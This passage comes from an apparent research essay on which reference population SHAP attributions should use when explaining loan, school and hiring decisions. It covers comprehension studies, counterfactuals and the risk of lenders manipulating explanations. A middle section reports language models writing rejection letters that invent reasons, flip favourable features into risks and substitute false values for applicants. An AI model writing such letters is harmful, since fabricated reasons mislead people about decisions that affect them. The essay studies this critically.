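An applicant has to realise there is a comparison group before knowing which one can help. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested this in medicine by showing explanations of a cancer-risk score to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The reference was one healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the patient's sex, with no symptoms. The SHAP charts showed this person's values beside the patient's, and a caption explained that the bars divided up the difference between the two risks.

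Participants then chose among four descriptions of what a bar's percentage meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The typical member of the public chose correctly about 32% of the time and the typical student about 24%. Still, 72% of the public sample and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four explanations they saw.

Printing the comparison on the chart was evidently not enough for people to recognise a definition based on it. The test was hard, though, because two of the four descriptions mentioned the baseline. One correctly described SHAP, and the other described a simpler method that changes one feature at a time to its baseline value. People who chose the second had noticed the comparison and misunderstood only the calculation, but the reported scores do not separate them from people who missed the comparison.

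Rago and colleagues also tested sentences that repeated the baseline each time, such as one saying that an age of 65 raised the risk by about 29 percentage points relative to an age of 40. Members of the public rated their own understanding of these sentences at 6.55 out of 10, compared with 5.62 for SHAP charts. Charts of the simpler method, which the sentences also used, scored only 5.49, so the wording probably explains the higher rating. The students rated the sentences and charts of that method about equally. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, not how well they did, and people were no better at recognising the definition of the simpler method than that of SHAP.

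A clear explanation may make some mistakes more likely. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an online study with 200 participants, people who easily understood the information in an explanation were more inclined to assume things it didn't specify. If an explanation leaves out the reference population, readers may well supply their own.

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) turned the home-equity data into applications for a higher credit card limit and interviewed nine people about a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score changes with one feature. The interviewees generally understood what each explanation contained, but when they needed something it left out, they often made a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked. Some took the sign of a SHAP value as the direction in which to change the feature.

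Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells users what the current explanation cannot show and why, then offers a more suitable one. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. This suggests that stating an explanation's limits can change how people read it. However, the chatbot did several things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of naming a comparison group.

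### Attributions compared with counterfactuals

Counterfactuals avoid some of these problems because they directly describe a change and its result. State and colleagues consulted legal experts about a rejected loan, and the experts found counterfactuals somewhat more useful than SHAP. The experts described a SHAP chart for the applicant as "somewhat useful", "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and disagreed about whether it would help a customer contest the decision. A small majority thought counterfactuals would. One expert thought counterfactuals would please customers by telling them how to improve, but could not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

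The experts wanted information about the individual customer, which supports explaining single decisions over summarizing the whole model. They did not compare two SHAP charts with different references, so their answers don't show whether a comparison group more similar to the customer would have given them what they wanted.

People misread counterfactuals too. Most interviewees in the credit-limit study assumed that the features a counterfactual changed were the most important ones. This is the reverse of the mistake of reading a SHAP value as advice. In the loan example, a counterfactual might change only utilisation, from 60% to 40%, even though account age contributes just as much to the gap between the applicant and the typical accepted applicant.

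Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, studied a third kind of explanation. A semi-factual describes a change that would leave the decision the same, such as "Even if you asked for a $10k loan, you would still be refused". It can show an applicant that a tempting change would achieve nothing, which an attribution cannot do. Aryal and Keane used SHAP to find another feature that helps keep the decision the same, and added it to the semi-factual as a reason.

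Fifteen lay people each compared the two forms in 32 loan scenarios and picked the one they thought more useful to the customer. They chose the version with the reason 80% of the time for rejected loans and 69% for accepted ones. The result suggests that people want a reason as well as a description of what would happen. But the longer version contained everything in the shorter one, and the participants judged its usefulness without using it.

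None of these studies asked rejected applicants to explain or act on their own rejections. The participants judged invented applicants and patients, or cases from existing datasets, or answered as legal experts. No study gave lay readers attributions for the same decision measured against two different populations. A direct test would recruit people a lender had just refused and show some of them attributions measured against all applicants, and others attributions measured against similar accepted applicants. Telling only half the people in each group which population was used would separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of knowing where they come from. The researchers could then check whether the applicants understood the main reason for the refusal, noticed an error in their file, or chose a change that would reverse the model's decision. For now, the claim that person-specific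 references help applicants rests on simulations and on the argument about what applicants want to know.

### When a language model writes the letter

Many applicants may never see a chart, because software can turn the attributions into sentences. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) uses a simple rule that describes each number as above or below average. Language models can write more naturally. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people reported understanding SHAP charts better when generated text put the charts in context.

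Such text often adds its own comparison. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write letters about unfavourable decisions in credit, employment and education. Each prompt gave the person's three largest SHAP values and listed the person's features beside the averages for the accepted group. One letter tells a rejected borrower that the requested 48-month loan is far longer than the approved applicants' average of about 18 months, and calls this the most influential factor.

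A reader would naturally assume that the ranking comes from the same comparison. Van den Bulck and colleagues do not say which population they used for the SHAP values, and in the prompt they tell the language model only that a SHAP value measures a feature's influence on the prediction. If they let the software use the counts stored in the model's trees, the values compare the borrower with the training population, which includes people the model would reject.

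In the loan example, such a letter could contradict itself. Account age counts 10 points in the applicant's favour relative to all applicants, but the average accepted applicant has an account twice as old. A language model given both facts would have to write that the account's age helped and then that it was only half the usual age, because the two facts are relative to different populations.

The student data probably contain a real case of this. The hypothetical school assigned remedial classes to every student whose predicted risk of failing was 10% or more. For a third of those students, the three largest SHAP values all pointed towards passing. This would make sense if the average risk in the reference population was well above 10%, because a student could then be safer than average and still be over the threshold. If the reference were instead the students the school did not assign,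 who are all below 10%, every assigned student's attributions would add up to a higher risk of failing.

When reasons were missing, some language models invented them. Two models from Mistral AI presented favourable features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Presenting a favourable feature as a reason for the bad decision was the most common kind of error in the study, and accounted for 86% of the mistakes about a feature's direction. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

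When explaining refused promotions, GPT-4o mini also sometimes replaced an employee's value with the most common value among accepted employees and based its explanation on that. Employees with job offers from other companies read that they had received few offers.

A more capable model removes most of these errors but not the mismatch between populations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter about the 48-month loan. The letter got full marks for accuracy because every value, direction and rank agreed with the prompt, but it advises the borrower to ask for a loan "ideally closer to 18 months". Eighteen months is the average loan length among approved applicants, and the procedure did not include running the credit model to see whether it would approve a shorter loan.

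## When a fixed reference population is the right choice

Albini and colleagues object to fixed populations on behalf of people who want to reverse a decision against them, but they grant that a comparison with the whole training set may be useful to a model's developers. A developer who sees a surprisingly high risk score often wants to know what makes the case unusual, and only a comparison with cases in general can show that. Some arguments for a fixed population also apply when the explanation is for a rejected applicant.

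### Comparing a case with the model's average

Hentschel agrees with Albini and colleagues that the question should determine the references, but starts from a different question and arrives at a fixed population. The question is why a model produced this output rather than its average output, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Hentschel's references are real cases whose own outputs are close to that average. In the ideal version, with unlimited data, they follow the distribution

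$$Q_N = P\bigl(X \mid f(X) = f_0\bigr).$$

The whole population has the same average output, but many of its members may be far above or below it.

To build the set, the software takes a fixed number of cases, say 100, with outputs nearest to $f_0$. If their average output differs slightly from $f_0$, it slides this window up or down the range of outputs until the average is as close to $f_0$ as possible. No step is random, so the same model and data always give the same references, without the sampling variation described earlier.

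Hentschel tests the idea on the earlier sampling-error example, $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, in which both features average 0. The average output is 2, but an input with both features at their means gives only 1. A case with $x_1$ near 0 needs an $x_2$ of about 1 to reach 2, so cases with near-average outputs tend to have a high $x_2$. The 101 references in the test averaged about 0.56 for $x_2$ and about 1.44 for $(x_1-1)^2$, compared with population averages of 0 and 2. The table applies these figures to a case with $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 0$, whose output is 4.

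| References | Average output | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each feature | 1 | +3.00 | 0 | +3 |
| One constructed input | 2 | +3.62 | −1.62 | +2 |
| Whole population | 2 | +2.00 | 0 | +2 |
| Real cases with outputs near 2 | 2 | +2.56 | −0.56 | +2 |

With the mean input as the reference, the attributions explain a gap of 3, although the case's output is only 2 above the average. The constructed input gives the right gap but lies where there are hardly any data, so the split between the features depends on one unusual point. The last two rows are both reasonable. The second feature gets 0 against the whole population because its value is exactly average. It gets −0.56 against Hentschel's references because cases with average outputs usually have a higher value for that feature.

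The method needs cases near the average, and some models, such as the moving company's, have none. When such cases are scarce, Hentschel widens the band and recommends reporting how many references it contains and how far their average output is from $f_0$.

Cases with similar outputs can have very different inputs, so comparisons with them can still cancel out when averaged. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, two groups of references had almost the same average prediction, but the hour of day raised the prediction relative to one group and lowered it relative to the other.

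For a rejected applicant, the average output is often the wrong thing to compare with, because the lender may reject average applicants too. Hentschel's method can be centred on the decision threshold $\tau$ instead, with more weight on references whose scores are closer to it:

$$\omega(r) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(f(r)-\tau)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The number $h$ sets the width of the band. If $h$ is 5 points, a reference 10 points from the threshold counts about 14% as much as one exactly on it. The formula weights both sides of the threshold equally, so it includes people who narrowly failed and people who narrowly passed.

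A reference population of applicants who narrowly passed is relevant to the decision and is the same for every applicant. It does not answer Albini and colleagues' objection that people with similar scores can have very different features. Its membership also depends on the model. Sudjianto and Burakov retrained their simulated credit model with two other software libraries, keeping the approval rate the same. Of the references that had narrowly passed under the original model, 87% passed under one of the new models and 78% to 82% under the other.

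### One yardstick for everyone

A fixed population also makes different people's explanations comparable. Suppose a second applicant in the loan example has a ten-year-old account, 75% utilisation and an income of $30,000, and scores 280. Accepted applicants similar to this person have, on average, twelve-year-old accounts, 55% utilisation and incomes of $25,000. The first applicant has a six-year-old account, 60% utilisation and an income of $50,000.

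| Applicant and references | Account age | Utilisation | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, all applicants | +10 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Second, all applicants | +50 | −50 | −25 | −25 |
| First, similar accepted applicants | 0 | −50 | +5 | −45 |
| Second, similar accepted applicants | −20 | −40 | +5 | −55 |

In the first two rows, the second applicant's account gets 40 more points than the first applicant's, which is exactly what four more years are worth. In the last two rows, the older account gets 20 fewer points than the newer one. The second applicant's higher utilisation also looks like the smaller problem there, and the two incomes look equally good despite a $20,000 difference.

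The reference averages are the same for both people, so they cancel in the first two rows. In a linear model, the difference between two people's attributions for a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - y_i)$, which depends only on the two people and the model. In other models, the references may still affect each feature's share of the difference between the two scores, but the shares always add up to that difference.

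A fixed reference population is useful to anyone who examines many decisions. In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) points out that with one fixed reference distribution, a population summary is the average of the individual attributions. The paper is about integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature on the way from a reference to the case, but the same is true of Shapley values. An auditor could average the attributions for men and for women, subtract one set from the other, and get a breakdown by feature of the difference in their average scores. With person-specific references, that breakdown could miss a large difference in income. If each group's references had incomes similar to its own, income might get an average attribution of zero for both groups.

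Attributions also stay additive across models when the reference population is chosen without regard to the model. CF-SHAP lacks this property, but so do Hentschel's near-average references.

The best reply is that a rejected applicant has little use for a stranger's attributions, and a US notice doesn't have to include numbers. A lender could use a fixed population for monitoring and person-specific references for its letters. But applicants may still compare letters. The second applicant's letter would give account age as a reason and the first applicant's would not, even though the second applicant's account is older. The lender would have to explain that it had compared the two applicants with different people.

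### When similar people share the disadvantage

Suppose the lender in the loan example starts deducting 40 points from anyone who lives in a certain district, which is home to 10% of applicants. One resident has an eight-year-old account, 50% utilisation and an income of $60,000. These are worth 340 points, which would be enough for a loan at any other address, but the deduction lowers the score to 300 and the lender says no.

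In a comparison with all applicants, living in the district gets an attribution of −40 × (1 − 0.1) = −36. Utilisation gets 0, and account age and income count in the applicant's favour, so the address is the only feature that counts against the applicant. Suppose instead that the references are accepted applicants from the same district with the same account age and income but 35% utilisation. They score 330 after the deduction. Utilisation then gets −30 and the address gets 0, so the explanation omits the address penalty and the applicant would conclude that the problem was a credit card balance.

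Similarly, the simulated applicant's serious delinquency was no longer the main reason once every reference applicant also had a late account. An address is more troubling because it can stand in for race. Shanklin and colleagues note that notices cannot discourage discrimination if a lender can give an innocuous reason for a decision based on a protected characteristic.

However, similar references do not always have the same disadvantage. If a share $s$ of the references live in the district, the attribution is $-40(1-s)$, so the penalty disappears only if they all do. CF-SHAP's search might not select only residents. With residents coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, the two quantiles are 1 and 0.9, so a different address adds only 0.1 to the distance. Outsiders with similar finances could easily be closer to the applicant than residents with better finances. Most of the references would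 be residents if the lender required addresses to match, or if other features were closely tied to the district.

A fixed population can also hide a common disadvantage. If 90% of applicants lived in the district, the comparison with everyone would give the address only −4. Person-specific references can do better than either comparison if they match the applicant on everything except the address. Accepted outsiders with the same finances score 340, so the address gets the full −40 and every other feature gets 0. But someone has to suspect the address before setting up that comparison, whereas people can discover the penalty from the comparison with all applicants without looking for it.

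### Who picks the comparison

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish two settings for explanations. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, the provider and the recipient of the explanation want the same thing. In an adversarial setting, such as a loan rejection, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender has an incentive to make its decision hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that the usual methods leave so many choices open that a lender could pick the explanation that suits it without anyone noticing.

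Choosing references for each person gives the lender more of that freedom, because the lender decides how to measure similarity, how many people to include and which features must match. In the loan example, a matching rule alone changed the attributions.

A fixed population still leaves room for manipulation, because someone has to draw a sample from it. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed in experiments that a background sample selectively drawn from a fixed population could shrink the attribution of a sensitive feature by up to 90% without any change to the model. An auditor who relies on such a comparison therefore needs to control the sample as well as the choice of population.

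Person-specific references can also follow a strict rule. If a lender commits to using the 100 nearest accepted applicants by a stated measure of distance, it can't choose references separately for each applicant. It can still choose a convenient rule at the start, such as one that requires addresses to match. Hentschel says that tying the references to the question removes much of the analyst's discretion. That is true once the question is settled, but the lender can change the explanation before then by choosing the average output over the approval threshold.

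Bordt and colleagues suggest that anyone who doesn't want a lender to have such discretion should forbid black-box models and favour ones that people can interpret directly. This would help with the district, because anyone who could see the lender's formula would find the 40-point deduction. But it would not settle which reasons belong in a short notice, because even for a formula this simple, the main reason for a rejection depends on the comparison group.

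### When few similar people were accepted

A person-specific comparison needs similar people whom the model accepted, and there may be very few. Suppose a search finds only five for the loan applicant. Replacing one whose account is 6 years old with one whose account is 16 years old raises the average account age by two years and lowers the attribution for account age by 20 points. With 100 references, the same replacement would lower it by only 1 point.

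The lender could widen its search to find 100 people, but they would be less like the applicant, and the comparison would start to resemble the fixed one it was meant to improve on. The problem is worst for people with unusual finances and for members of groups the lender has rarely accepted, and these applicants may have the most reason to question the decision.

A fixed population of all accepted applicants is equally available to everyone and much larger than a fixed band near the threshold. The band is less reliable because it may contain very few people, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's home-equity data.

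A lender can deal with a scarcity of references by setting a minimum number and a maximum distance in advance. If the search fails, it can use the fixed population and tell the applicant that it did so. A failed search also shows that either the model rejects nearly everyone in the applicant's position or the data contain few such people. Hentschel's advice to report the number of references and their average output would be just as useful here.

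### Making the choice visible

Publishing the selection rule in advance would stop a lender from adjusting the comparison after seeing an applicant's file. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices behind an evaluation of explanations and the reasons for them, so that others can examine both. Lenders could do the same for their choice of references. A critic could then object to a rule that matches applicants by address before it hid anything. The rule would reveal little about the model, unlike a long list of counterfactuals.

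The explanation itself should name the comparison group. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies, intended partly to make clear what a method compares the input with. A lender could name the group in one sentence, such as "We compared you with the 100 accepted applicants whose finances were most similar to yours." That may not be enough, though, since most readers in Rago and colleagues' study misunderstood the percentages on charts that stated the comparison.

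Reporting two comparisons would protect applicants against the weaknesses of each. The resident of the penalised district would learn that the address lowered their score by 36 points relative to all applicants, and that similar residents who got loans used less of their credit. If both comparisons give the same main reason, the applicant can be more confident that it does not depend on the choice of references. If the main reasons differ, as they did between random and similar references for about a third of the simulated applicants, the lender can give both.

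Using two comparisons makes an explanation longer, but two reasons from each would not exceed the four that the official US commentary describes as useful. The commentary also permits a comparison with all applicants, so including one should not create a new legal problem.

The suitable references depend on who is asking and what they want to know.

| Who asks | Question | Suitable reference distribution |
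|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why is this output so far from the model's average? | Real cases with outputs near the average, the same for every case explained |
| Auditor | Does the model penalise people for where they live? | One population for everyone, with a sample drawn by the auditor, followed by people with matching finances who live elsewhere |
| Regulator | Does the lender choose its reasons by the same standard for everyone? | A fixed group that narrowly passed, selected by a rule published in advance |
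| Rejected applicant | Why did the lender reject me when it accepted people like me? | Similar accepted applicants, plus a fixed accepted population to reveal disadvantages they share |
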